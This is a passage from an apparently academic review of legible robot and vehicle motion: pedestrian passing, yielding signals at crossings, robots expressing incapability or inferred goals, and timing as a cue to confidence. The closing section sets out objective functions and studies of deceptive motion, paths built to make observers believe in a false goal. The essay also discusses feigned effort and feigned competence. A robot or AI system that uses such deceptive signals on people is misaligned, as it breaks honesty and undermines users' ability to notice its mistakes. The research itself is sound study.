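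But a concession depends on a good prediction, and the robot predicts only that she will continue as she is. Suppose she drifts slightly left to avoid a door handle and hasn't thought about the robot. The robot infers that she prefers the left and moves to the other side, which leaves the left open to her. She goes there, and the prediction looks correct. Nobody could tell from the recorded paths alone whether the robot had yielded to her choice or made it for her. Social momentum works in much the same way, since it amplifies an emerging passing side whether or not anyone meant to start it.

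Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, describe a robot in which this amplification is explicit. A number z stands for the robot's leaning, positive for left and negative for right. If the person walks straight at a robot with no bias of its own, z changes at the rate

−rz + u tanh(αz)

where r is a resistance that pulls the robot back towards neutral, α sets how strongly a leaning reinforces itself, and u is the robot's attention, which rises as the person approaches. For small leanings, this is about (uα − r)z. As long as u is below r/α, a leaning dies away and the robot goes straight on. Above that value, even the tiniest leaning grows until the robot has firmly committed to a side. This guarantees that the robot won't dither, even if the person never reacts to it. It doesn't guarantee that she will like the side.

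The full version also accounts for the person's heading and any bias the designer has given the robot. The robot favours the left if γ tan η + b is positive and the right if it is negative. Here η is the angle at which she is veering off the direct line to the robot, γ is the weight the robot gives to this, and b is its bias. With γ = 3 and b = 0.5, which Cathcart and colleagues use in their illustrations, she has to veer by about 9.5 degrees before her heading outweighs the bias. With no bias, the slightest turn is enough. A designer can therefore choose how far the person has to veer before the robot gives way. But once the robot has committed to a side, a mild preference for the other side no longer makes it switch.

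That firmness is useful because a robot and a person who both keep adapting can get stuck in the back-and-forth that Siebinga simulated, each conceding to the other's last move. A robot that eventually stops adapting breaks the deadlock, and from then on its motion is a push if the person wanted the same side. The fixed-side robot pushed in this sense from the start, and the 51% figure suggests that people mostly gave way.

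The people passing the robot may not have had much choice about which side to take. When a robot arm swings to one side of a table to show which of two cups it is reaching for, the cups stay where they are, and the swing changes only what the observer believes. But a robot that swings to one side of a hallway 2 metres wide also takes up that side, so a person who understands the movement perfectly and disagrees with it still has to walk round.

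## Giving way at a crossing

A robot could use a light, a recorded sentence or the word "walk" on a display to show that it is about to let someone pass, without moving in any special way. Words are hard to misread and don't require a detour, so a designer might reasonably ask why a robot should exaggerate its motion instead.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared these channels on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. They recruited 210 people online and showed each person ten clips from a set of 78, each about ten seconds long. The clips showed Spot at a crossing, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. After each clip, participants guessed what Spot would do next from six options, such as turning left or letting the pedestrian go ahead. They also rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence and their trust in Spot to move safely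 around people.

Spot's route stayed the same within each situation, and only the signal changed. To signal with body language, Spot leaned or pointed its arm towards a turn, stretched forward before moving ahead, and bowed, crouched or sat down to give way. With no signal, people answered correctly about 14% of the time, roughly chance with six options. Accuracy was 44% with body language, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Adding another signal to an explicit one didn't raise accuracy further.

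Compared with no signal, body language tripled people's accuracy but lowered their average confidence from 4.7 to 4.2. Speech and text raised it to over 5.5. People who saw no signal were mostly wrong but moderately confident, presumably because a robot that is walking normally looks as if it will carry on. Trust did not differ significantly between signals, and participants were not asked about comfort. When body language contradicted an explicit signal, people's confidence dropped, but not below its level with no signal.

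The test conditions were close to ideal for text. An enlarged display showed the words "TURNING LEFT", and one of the answers was "Turn Left", so the 88% mostly reflects people's ability to read the words. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may make explicit signals seem more effective than they would be on real streets, where there is noise, viewing angles can be awkward and some people speak other languages.

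The body language was also quite different from the legible motion of a reaching arm, because nobody had optimised it and much of it was gesture. A bow takes a robot the same time and effort whether it then waits or walks on, so an observer who assumes that robots move efficiently can't tell from the bow which it will do unless she knows the convention. Braking, by contrast, is evidence that a car will stop, because a car that is going to drive on loses time by braking, and people have watched cars brake all their lives.

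### How people read a braking car

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) report that at crossings without traffic lights, pedestrians seem to judge mainly by a car's deceleration and rely less on gestures, flashing lights or horns. Similarly, in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), people rated a car's speed, distance and yielding behaviour as more important to their decision than any explicit cue. Whether they crossed in front of the car depended largely on whether it yielded, and its five different exteriors made little difference.

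But people are poor at seeing deceleration. They seem to work it out by comparing a car's speed at different moments, and they are not very good at judging speed either. *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure of what a pedestrian can see. As a car approaches, it takes up a larger angle in her view. Dividing that angle by the rate at which it grows gives τ (tau), roughly the time until the car arrives if it keeps its present speed.

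If the car doesn't brake, τ falls by one second every second, so its rate of change is −1. If the car brakes steadily and would stop exactly where she is standing, the rate is −0.5. Anything above −0.5 means that the car is braking hard enough to stop before it reaches her. For steady braking, the rate works out as

rate of change of τ = −1 + D / (2(D − s))

where D is the car's present distance from her and s is the distance at which it will stop.

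Suppose a car starts braking 27.5 metres from the pedestrian. If it will stop 2.5 metres from her, the rate is −0.45, only just on the safe side. To stop 7.5 metres from her, it has to brake harder, and the rate is −0.31. Stopping well short of the line should therefore make the car's intent easier to see as soon as it starts braking. This prediction follows from geometry and still needs testing, because experimenters usually keep the stopping point fixed and vary when the car brakes.

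Tian and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a simulator, a room where they could walk across a street projected on the walls and floor. The car was 3 or 6 seconds away and braked at once, braked later or didn't brake. People crossed earlier when the car braked at once, and in a separate task they were also better at judging whether it was stopping. Worryingly, they took slow cars to be yielding even when the cars weren't.

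### A van on a test track

In *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 43 participants stood beside a test track in Braunschweig while a real van approached from the right at 30 kilometres per hour. The researchers described it as automated, but a driver sat behind blacked-out windows. The van began braking either gently from 27.5 metres away or harder from 20 metres away, and stopped 7.5 metres away in both cases. Participants had to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding, and they wore ear muffs so that they couldn't hear its electric motor slowing down.

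With no light on the van, it made little difference to when people set off whether the van braked early or late. Counted from the point where early braking began, they set off after 3.06 seconds with early braking and 2.84 seconds with late braking. Counted from the start of late braking, the second figure is 1.94 seconds. That leaves out the 0.9 seconds the van needed to get from the first braking point to the second, so it makes late braking look much clearer than it was.

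If the van braked as planned, it had slowed to about 11 kilometres per hour by the time the average person set off, whether it had braked early or late. People may have been waiting for the van to be slow rather than for it to start braking. This explanation would fit the mistake that Tian and colleagues found, but two braking patterns are too few to establish it.

In the simulator, people did cross earlier when the vehicle braked early. The instructions may explain why this result differs from the one at the test track. Simulator participants could cross whenever they felt safe, while test track participants had to wait until they recognised that the van was yielding.

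### Braking, dipping and swerving for show

A car can exaggerate its yielding as a robot arm exaggerates a reach. Lau and colleagues describe an experiment by Dey and others in which a real car did this by braking too early. It braked hard from 45 metres away, at 5.17 m/s², then crept forward to stop 5 metres from the pedestrian. An ordinary, gentler stop from the same place needed only 2.4 m/s². When the car also had a light that indicated yielding, people were more willing to cross with either pattern than when it braked hard from 24 metres. So braking early helps, but this result gives no reason to prefer the exaggerated version to the gentler stop.

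Creeping forward may undo the benefit of braking early. The review *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that people understand a car's intent sooner when it brakes early, but that a car that approaches slowly while yielding can be harder to understand. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) adds that late, abrupt braking seems aggressive and that unusual trajectories can make people mistrust the car.

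The front of a car dips when it brakes, and designers can make it dip more. *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2021) describes an experiment by Dietrich and others that compared a normal dip with no dip, an enlarged dip and a dip that came before the braking. People disliked all three artificial versions because they expected the dip to match the deceleration. The 2023 review lists strong dipping among the things that help people understand a car sooner, so an enlarged dip might work despite being unpopular. But a dip is good evidence of braking only because braking causes it. If software can make a car dip at any time, the dip becomes another display with a fairly obscure meaning.

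Sripada and colleagues tested a third kind of exaggeration, in which the car moves sideways within its lane. They showed animations of an approaching car to 1,104 people in 66 countries, who held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. For half of them, the car moved towards the pedestrian's side when it was going to stop and away when it wasn't. For the other half, it did the opposite.

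Moving towards the pedestrian worked better as a sign of yielding, and larger movements worked better than smaller ones. This makes sense, even though a car that steers towards someone could be a threat, because a car that isn't going to stop has good reason to leave a person plenty of room. When researchers in an earlier study asked drivers to show through their driving that they would not stop, most moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian.

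Even so, most people did not understand the signal. When asked afterwards why the car had steered left or right, about 34% gave the correct explanation, and 10% thought something was wrong with the car or its driver. A car that drifts across its lane can look broken, as can a robot hand that swings too wide. In a pilot study, where people were not repeatedly asked how intuitive the car's behaviour was, only 7% explained the steering correctly, and 23% thought the car was reacting to a pedestrian.

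People also found the turn indicator an intuitive sign that a car would stop, although it flashed just as often on cars that didn't. Sripada and colleagues suggest that the light reminded people of drivers about to park.

### What a light adds

In some trials at the test track, the van had a band of cyan light below its windscreen. The light was off, shone steadily to show that the van was automated, or pulsed slowly to show that it was yielding. The pulsing always began when the van was 27.5 metres away, even when the van did not start braking until it was 20 metres away.

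With the pulsing light, people set off an average of 1.96 seconds after early braking began and 1.08 seconds after late braking began. Measured from the start of the pulsing, the averages were 1.96 and 1.98 seconds, so the timing of the braking made almost no difference. When people set off, the van was still travelling at 18 or 19 kilometres per hour, compared with 11 when there was no light.

The light therefore saved people about a second. This matches the figure in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), which notes that a second may not justify the cost of the technology. A second hardly matters to one person crossing a quiet street, but a car that doesn't have to stop completely at each crossing might save a good deal of time over a day.

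The pulsing light also made people feel safer and trust the van more than the steady light did. With the pulsing light, trust averaged 5.84 out of 7 when the van braked early and 5.23 when it braked late. Without a light, there was no significant difference (5.14 and 5.00). Apparently, people didn't mind late braking in itself, but trusted the van less when the light started to pulse before the van slowed down.

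Seven of the 43 people set off before the late-braking van had begun to brake. They had good reason to trust the pulsing light, because the researchers had taught them what it meant and it was correct every time. However, they were relying on it to step in front of a van that was still travelling at full speed. Lau and colleagues point out that participants in the experiment by Dey and others paid more attention to the car's motion, but those participants only reported how willing they were to cross and never stepped into the road.

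A simple precaution is to switch on the light only once the car is braking. This needn't cause a delay if the car also brakes early. When the light began pulsing as the van started to brake, people still set off 1.1 seconds sooner than without it.

### Learning what a light means

People have to learn what a light means, but Lau and colleagues cite a study in which participants understood a light band after three encounters at most. They also cite a simulator experiment in which different displays made no difference to when people started crossing, although people crossed sooner if someone had explained the displays to them. A real pedestrian usually gets no explanation, and different manufacturers might use different lights. Text avoids this problem for people who know the language and are close enough to read the words.

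Once people have learned the signal, they also draw conclusions from its absence. In the test-track study, people rated the van's behaviour as less safe with the steady light (4.42 out of 7) than with no light (4.88). The researchers think people were waiting for the light to pulse, and when it didn't, the van's slowing down didn't match what they expected. If only some yielding cars pulse their lights, pedestrians may wait needlessly for the others or wrongly conclude that they won't stop.

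Displays that give more information can also distract pedestrians. In another study that Lau and colleagues describe, a light followed pedestrians to show that the car had detected them. They took longer to cross, and in interviews people complained of too much information.

Motion has advantages over displays here because everyone who can see the car can see it slow down, and nobody has to wonder whom the braking is meant for. The word "walk" on a display could be meant for one person but read by another, who is standing where the car can't see her or is about to step into a different lane. Most of these experiments put one pedestrian in front of one car, so they don't reveal this weakness.

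Motion is a poor signal when a car is already moving slowly or has stopped. A slow car can't decelerate much further, and a stopped car looks the same whether it is going to wait for ten seconds or pull away at once. Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first by looking at each other, which isn't possible if nobody is driving. This is the strongest argument for an explicit signal, but it applies to a narrower set of situations than most of the experiments test.

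### The car in the next lane

A car's yielding signal applies only to that car, but a person crossing a wide road has to get past other cars too. Ye, Li and colleagues (*Are eHMIs always helpful?*, 2026) studied this in virtual reality with 45 people in their twenties. Two streams of driverless cars approached in adjacent lanes at 14.4 kilometres per hour, and in each trial only the cars in one lane yielded.

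Some cars displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), some described what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and others displayed nothing. The researchers counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both watching the cars that weren't yielding and waiting for them, compared with trials in which the yielding cars had no text. The table shows the share of people misled in each arrangement.

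| Text on the yielding cars | Text on the other cars | Near lane yields | Far lane yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | 42% | 53% |
| Description | None | 16% | 11% |
| Advice | Advice | 4% | 47% |
| Advice | Description | 4% | 9% |
| Description | Description | 29% | 7% |
| Description | Advice | 31% | 11% |

The first two rows are the easiest to interpret, and probably the most relevant while only some cars have displays. When a yielding car displayed "Walk" and the cars in the other lane displayed nothing, about half the people paid too little attention to the other lane. "Braking" misled far fewer, presumably because it clearly describes one car, while "Walk" sounds like a judgement about the whole road.

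The results in the other rows are less consistent. When the near lane yielded, a "Stop" on the far cars reduced the share of people misled by "Walk" from 42% to 4%. When the far lane yielded, a "Stop" on the near cars barely helped, although people had to pass those cars first. Descriptions misled more people than advice did when the near lane yielded and the far cars had text. These reversals are weak evidence because the study had only 45 participants and used such an indirect measure.

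People who were "misled" were not necessarily hit, nor did they necessarily step out at the wrong moment. Ye and colleagues also measured the time between a person leaving the path of the near-lane cars and the next car arriving there. This margin averaged 2.6 seconds when no car had text and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds when cars in one or both lanes did. Margins below 1.5 seconds, which the researchers treat as serious conflicts, were more common among people who had paid too little attention. In the near lane, they were also more common among people who had greater trust in automated vehicles or their displays.

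People who accepted these smaller margins didn't always cross sooner. They waited 11.7 seconds on average when no car had text. When only the near cars had it, the wait fell to 7.6 seconds with advice and 8.9 seconds with descriptions. When cars in both lanes had text, the wait rose to between 13.4 and 15 seconds because people had more to read and the messages disagreed.

The 2024 review recommends using displays only when it is safe to cross, because people more often misinterpret a message that a car won't yield. The 4% figure for "Stop" on the far cars suggests that such messages can sometimes prevent a dangerous mistake, so this rule may be too broad. In any case, a car can detect whether it is braking, but it can't determine whether it is safe to cross unless it can sense every lane and predict what the drivers in them will do.

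People can also trust motion too much. A car may slow down to turn, park or let a passenger out, so a pedestrian who assumes that any slow car is yielding will sometimes walk in front of one that is about to speed up again. In some of the animations by Sripada and colleagues, a car with its indicator on slowed from 40 to 20 kilometres per hour and drove past without stopping. To someone waiting at the kerb, the first second or two of this slowing would look much like giving way.

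## Showing what the robot believes or cannot do

An observer can infer a robot's goal from its motion because the robot makes progress towards that goal. An arm that has gripped a cup but can't lift it makes no progress, so its path stops providing evidence of its goal just when the observer might want to help. Other robots, such as an assistive arm steered with a joystick, have no goal of their own to reveal. The user knows which object she wants, but not which object the robot has inferred.

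### Lifting with the elbow

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motions for a robot that has found it can't finish a task. They wanted the motions to show an observer both what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't. Earlier robots had repeated the failing action, but an arm that keeps reaching for a cup and backing off never shows the lifting motion.

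Their solution keeps the hand where it got stuck and has the rest of the body make the movement that the hand would have made. If the robot can't lift a cup, its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises. If it can't push a shelf, its base, shoulder and elbow move towards the shelf while its hand stays put. A computer finds this attempt by minimizing

Σ d(movement of a body part, missing movement of the hand) + (1/λ) Σ (step size)²

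on the condition that the hand doesn't move and the robot hits nothing. The missing movement runs from the point where the hand got stuck to the point it should have reached, d measures the mismatch, and the second sum keeps the motion smooth.

Two methods that were more obvious worked badly. Copying the joint rotations of a successful lift made the elbow go down. Copying the movement of each body part in a successful push made the robot swing to the left, because an elbow moves inwards as the arm straightens.

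The choice of d mattered too. Penalizing the squared difference between the movements produced a barely visible push. Rewarding any large movement in roughly the right direction made the elbow twist inwards during the lift. Kwon and colleagues chose a reward proportional to the length of the movement times (cos θ)^k, where θ is the angle between it and the missing movement. With k = 1, a movement 1.5 units long and 45 degrees off course earns 1.06, more than the 1 earned by a perfectly aligned movement of one unit. With k = 3, the value they used in their user studies, it earns only 0.53. The higher k still allows an attempt big enough to notice, but keeps size from making up for a wrong direction.

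In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and preferred three attempts to one. In the main study, 120 participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks: lifting a heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, or pushing an immovable shelf forwards or sideways. Half saw the robot attempt the task. The other half saw it back away from the object and return three times, with the same timing.

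Of those who saw the attempt, 95% picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% of those who saw repeated failure. The attempt helped most with the two pushing tasks, since a hand on a cup already suggests lifting.

People found the cause harder to identify. The wrong options included a breakdown, not knowing how to do the task and waiting for permission. After repeated failure, people gave the true cause an average rank of 3.02, no better than random ordering. The attempt improved the average to 1.98, but at least about a quarter of people must still have ranked another cause first. The researchers also considered "not strong enough" a plausible answer, but the attempt had no significant effect on its ratings, perhaps because few people would blame a lack of strength when a door is locked.

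The method only covers tasks in which the robot's hand can't get where it needs to go. It can't show that the robot has failed to grip something or that its camera hasn't found the cup.

### An attempt that cannot succeed

The robot detects the failure before it starts its attempt, so raising the elbow is closer to mime than to effort. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes the philosopher John Danaher, for whom a robot commits "superficial state deception" when it uses a deceptive signal to suggest "some capacity or internal state that it actually lacks". *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* gives the example of a robot that expresses pain. A robot that acts out straining at a cup seems to fit the definition too.

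However, the attempt correctly conveys that the robot was supposed to lift the cup and that the cup is too heavy for it. A person who believes both will probably respond correctly, by lifting the cup herself or emptying it first. The false suggestion that the robot is still trying does less harm, but she might wait for the next tug to succeed or keep her hands away so as not to interfere. The robot could prevent this by stopping and asking for help.

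The attempt would be plainly dishonest if the robot could lift the cup but its owner had told it not to. In the study, "waiting for permission" was a wrong answer, and the attempt lowered people's ratings of the wrong answers. It would presumably also lower their ratings of "waiting for permission" when that was the right answer.

When people compared the two motions directly, they considered the robot that made the attempt to be more trustworthy and were more eager to help it. The study can't show whether they wanted to help because they understood the problem or because they felt sorry for the robot.

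A display of effort may also add little if the robot can speak. *ELEGNT* (Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a lamp-like robot built at Apple. In one scenario, a person told it to reach a spot beyond its range. One version reached as far as it could and reported the problem aloud. The other hesitated, stretched, looked back at the person and shook its head before speaking. The 21 people who watched videos of this scenario did not rate the second version significantly higher for intelligence, engagement or their willingness to interact with it. One viewer thought that even the first version "seemed to struggle". Another warned that people would lose patience with the extra movement once the novelty wore off.

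### Which object the robot has inferred

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot infers her goal and assists. Engineers mostly develop it for people with motor impairments. Suppose a user wants a tissue that is close to a cup. If the robot correctly infers her goal, it helps move the arm straight toward the tissue, but the start of that path would also lead to the cup. She can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right goal, so she keeps steering when she could let go, and if the robot is wrong, she finds out late.

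*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that exaggerates its assistance to show which object it has inferred. The robot's "belief" is a list of probabilities, one for each object, which it updates by Bayes' rule from her joystick commands. It can't plan a whole path in advance, because she may do something unexpected at any moment. Instead, 30 times a second, it scores the small movements it could make next:

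legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most confusable other goal)

The probabilities come from a model that predicts how a user would steer towards each goal, rewarding progress and penalizing effort. A given movement takes the same effort whichever object the user wants, so effort cancels out. With two objects, the best-scoring movement is the one that makes the most progress towards the tissue relative to its progress towards the cup.

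The robot multiplies this score by a weight, λ, and adds a second score for getting close to the inferred goal. It considers only directions within a cone around the direct one, which limits the exaggeration much as a trust region does.

The researchers intend the user's share of control to show her how confident the robot is. The arm's movement is a weighted average of her command and the robot's. Her command has a weight of 0.6 when the robot gives its leading guess a probability of 60% or less. As that probability rises and the arm approaches the object, the weight of her command falls to a minimum of 0.2, and she can feel the arm responding less to the joystick. If she lets go, the robot takes over completely.

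This signal is ambiguous because her weight depends on distance as well as confidence. With the settings from the simulation study, her weight is 0.4 both when the robot is 80% sure and 100 pixels from the goal and when it is certain and 450 pixels away. Both of the paper's studies used the same sharing rule throughout, so they didn't test whether people could feel how confident the robot was.

### What users understood

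In the simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two objects that were only about 2 degrees apart when seen from the starting point. Each trial paused halfway, and participants were asked whether the robot had understood their intention and which object it had inferred. They rated the system separately, on scales from 1 to 10.

| | No legibility (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
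|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the robot understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the robot's inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legibility, people named the inferred goal about as well as they would have by guessing. Medium and high legibility did not differ significantly on either question or in joystick use, and some people found the high setting too assertive. As with the dot that Dragan and Srinivasa tested, moderate exaggeration provided nearly all the benefit.

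In the physical study, 15 people steered a robot arm towards one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart, five times with legible assistance and five times without. Legibility raised the average ratings for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Joystick input, averaged over time, fell by 27%, but reaching the box took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so total input fell by roughly 18%.

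For safety, the researchers didn't stop the arm partway to ask participants what it had inferred, so the only direct evidence that people understood the robot comes from the simulation. The high ratings make it unlikely that people steered less because they had given up resisting a more assertive robot.

Neither study tested a robot that was confident and wrong. The researchers acknowledge that clear, forceful assistance could then be harder for the user to ignore. For example, if the weight on her input has fallen to 0.2 and she pushes the joystick at full speed in the opposite direction to the robot, the arm still moves in the robot's direction at 60% of full speed. Her resistance is evidence against the inferred goal, so the robot's confidence should drop and the weight on her input should recover, but this takes longer the more certain the robot was.

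### Speed and pauses

The shape of a robot's path can show which goal it has inferred, but a robot that only slightly favours one goal can swing towards it as clearly as a robot that is certain. Speed and pauses are a more natural way to show how certain the robot is.

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed people a robot arm carrying a cup along the same path with different timings. First, 61 people described the robot in their own words. Many of the words, such as "careful" and "hesitant", concerned its confidence or competence, so the researchers measured these and other impressions in two experiments with 40 people each.

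In one experiment, the arm moved fast or slowly, with or without a pause. Pausing made the arm seem less confident and less competent. Moving faster made it seem more confident and the cup seem lighter, but had no significant effect on how competent the arm seemed. Surprisingly, pausing didn't make the cup seem heavier. In the other experiment, the arm changed speed while moving. More changes generally made a worse impression, but people liked an arm that started fast and then slowed down, perhaps because it seemed to be getting ready to hand over the cup.

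Zhou and colleagues explain the effect of pausing with a model like the one for goal inference. It assumes that the observer expects a robot to gather information as it moves, to see better when it moves slowly or stops, and to balance the time this takes against its remaining uncertainty. Uncertainty is 1/τ, where τ is the precision of what the robot knows. If a pause adds 0.5 to τ, a robot that starts with τ = 0.5 cuts its uncertainty from 2 to 1, while a robot that starts with τ = 1 cuts it from 1 to 0.67. The pause reduces uncertainty three times as much for the less certain robot, so a pause is evidence that the robot was unsure.

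The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence. That correlation is based on only eight timings, and the researchers chose the model's parameters to fit the same ratings. Fitting the model to random data in the same way gave an average correlation of only 0.3, so fitting alone doesn't explain the 0.86, but the model still needs to be tested on new motions.

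A pause can make a robot seem more intelligent rather than uncertain. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) studied Geister, a board game in which some pieces are bait. They asked eight men to move a piece in a way that showed they wanted the opponent to take it, and most paused longer before lifting it. When a robot arm paused this way, ten observers rated it as more intelligent, but their ratings of whether it seemed to want the piece taken did not reliably change.

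This is weak evidence. The researchers compared six timing changes on seven measures, and about two of those 42 comparisons would reach p < .05 by chance, which is how many did with the physical robot. But it is plausible that someone who stops before a move in a board game looks thoughtful, while a robot arm that stops halfway through carrying a cup looks lost. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) also warn that people may see a pause as caution in one setting and as a malfunction in another. They recorded 66 motions in which dancers guided a robot arm with varying degrees of hesitancy, but haven't yet tested how observers interpret them.

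### Looking sure and being sure

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* that a robot with a single style of movement may seem more certain than it should. For example, an arm that always moves briskly will look confident whatever its cameras have detected. The researchers showed 55 people four animations of an arm approaching an object. Forty-seven recognized the motion meant to look confident, and 34 recognized the hesitant one, which another 14 took for fearful. The four motions appeared together, with their names among the answers, so people could have matched some by elimination. In direct comparisons, 46 people thought an arm with a shorter pause looked more confident, while 2 chose the longer pause. Forty-nine thought a faster approach looked more confident, while 1 chose the slower one.

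Bector and colleagues set these motions by hand, so the arm looked hesitant without being uncertain about anything. A designer could use the same settings to make an unreliable robot look sure of itself. In *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, Hough and Schlangen (2017) warn that designers may feign a robot's competence to make it less tiresome to deal with, which leaves users unaware of how badly it has misunderstood them.

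Hough and Schlangen instead tied a robot's timing to its calculated confidence. The robot picked up puzzle pieces on spoken instructions, and its vision system often confused green with blue. One version moved more slowly when it was less sure which piece the speaker meant, and waited over the piece for

3 seconds × (1 − strength of the evidence)

before picking it up. With strong evidence of 0.9, the wait was 0.3 seconds, and with weak evidence of 0.3, it was 2.1 seconds. The other version always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds. Both let the speaker correct them.

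Eleven people watched videos of both versions and rated how confident the robot seemed. Their ratings correlated with its internal confidence at 0.73 when its timing varied and at 0.40 when it didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis treated 88 ratings of eight clips per version as independent, so the result is less certain than it appears. Ratings of how well the robot had understood correlated closely with its internal measure of understanding in both versions, presumably because viewers could hear the speaker correcting it.

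Those corrections depended on the speaker seeing the mistake. In one of Hough and Schlangen's examples, the robot mishears "green" as "grey" and heads for a blue piece. The speaker sees where it is going, says "no" and repeats the instruction. A mistaken belief does little harm if the robot shows it clearly and leaves time for a correction. If the robot looks confident without good grounds, the user has less reason to watch for a mistake, and if it also moves quickly, she has less time to stop it.

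The assistive arm shows its belief clearly but doesn't slow down when it is unsure. The robot always makes its own contribution at full speed, and the legibility score depends only on which goal is most probable. Once the user lets go of the joystick, the arm therefore moves the same way whether the robot is 51% or 99% sure. If its speed varied with its confidence, she could better judge when to keep hold of the joystick. This wouldn't help if the robot were certain and wrong, because it would move quickly towards the cup and she would have to rely on the shape of the path to see the mistake.

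## Motion designed to mislead

If a robot can calculate which goal an observer will infer from its path, it can choose a path that suggests the wrong goal. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa worked out how to plan such motion, and in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) they described seven studies of how people produce it and respond to it. They mention uses in the military, games and sport, and in physiotherapy, where a robot might trick patients into using more force.

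### Reversing the objective

The observer model is the same as for the two bottles, but a deceptive path makes the actual goal as improbable as possible in the observer's eyes, by minimizing

∫ P(actual goal | path up to t) dt

Unlike in the legibility score, every moment counts equally. The path must still end at the actual goal, so the observer finds out eventually.

Dragan and colleagues describe three strategies, each with its own objective. A robot that *exaggerates* picks a decoy goal, a false goal towards which it points the observer, and maximizes the decoy's probability over the whole path. With only two possible goals, this is the same as minimizing the probability of the actual one. A robot that *switches* points to the decoy for the first quarter of the motion, to the actual goal for the second quarter, and then repeats the pattern. A robot that stays *ambiguous* minimizes

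∫ | P(actual goal | path up to t) − P(decoy goal | path up to t) | dt

which keeps the observer's probabilities as close as possible to 50–50.

In the earlier example, swinging out to (2, 3) made the right-hand bottle 74% likely. If the hand swings out to (−2, 3) instead, the left-hand bottle becomes 74% likely. If the hand then goes straight to the right-hand bottle, the formula gives the left-hand bottle a higher probability for the first 65% of the path. This misleading path is 14% longer than the direct one because the hand has to come back from the left, while the swing to (2, 3) added only 4%.

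Staying ambiguous adds less distance. A hand that goes straight up between the bottles to (0, 8) and then turns right travels 6% further than necessary, and for nearly three quarters of the path an observer can't tell which bottle it is reaching for.

### How people would do it

Dragan and colleagues studied how people design deceptive paths by asking six novices and a senior animation designer to draw paths for a dot in 11 arrangements of goals. The novices first drew the path they would normally expect, which was always a straight line. When they had to deceive an observer in the scenes with two goals, they exaggerated the dot's motion towards the decoy in 67% of cases, switched between goals in 14%, went to the decoy without exaggerating in 7% and stayed ambiguous in 5%.

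Most of the exaggerated paths went over the top of the decoy, often circling it first, which some novices called hovering. The animator moved the dot sideways until it lined up with the decoy, took it nearly all the way there and then turned to the actual goal. He also drew a path that stayed ambiguous for longer, but he thought it would deceive people less because they would believe in the wrong goal more briefly and less confidently.

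The novices disagreed about timing. Most wanted the dot to move fast at the end, so that it would arrive before anyone realised what was happening. Others thought a slow dot would be more confusing, since people who are lost tend to walk slowly.

Six other people reached for objects on a table while a motion-capture system recorded their arm movements. Three of them exaggerated their reach towards the wrong object and turned away just before touching it, much as the model would. One reached for the wrong object in the ordinary way, because an opponent in a game would find an exaggerated reach suspicious. The model can't represent this suspicion, because in it a wider swing towards the wrong object only makes an observer more convinced.

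### What misled viewers

In an online test with 234 people, each person watched a dot follow part of a path, guessed its goal and rated their confidence. The dot followed either a straight line or one of three deceptive paths: a novice's hovering path, the animator's main path or an exaggerated path from the model. All three misled people significantly more than the straight line did (p < .0001).

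The model's path worked well until near the end, when 65% of viewers recognised the actual goal. The search bends paths smoothly and can't produce a sudden turn, so the dot had to start turning back early. The novice's hovering worked better at that stage. The animator's path was least convincing near the start, when some people thought the dot was veering back towards the actual goal.

A study with another 313 people compared the three strategies. Exaggeration misled viewers most, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and the differences between all three were significant. It makes sense that exaggeration misled more than ambiguity, because someone who has no idea which of two goals is right will still guess correctly about half the time, while an exaggerated path can make nearly everyone confident in the wrong goal.

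The ambiguous path misled people somewhat more than the model predicted. Surprisingly many viewers were sure the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals when it was moving straight up the middle. With the switching path, some people judged the goal by the dot's latest movement, and others by the side where it had spent more time.

The model also worked for a real robot arm with seven joints. When 120 people online guessed which of two bottles the arm was reaching for, the exaggerated reach misled far more of them than the predictable one. Their explanations fit the principle of rational action. One person thought the arm's first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion" for reaching the other bottle. When the arm finally turned towards its actual goal, some people explained away the turn, for example as an adjustment to get the hand at the right angle. A few guessed correctly from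 the start because of false beliefs about how the arm could move.

### Searching every route

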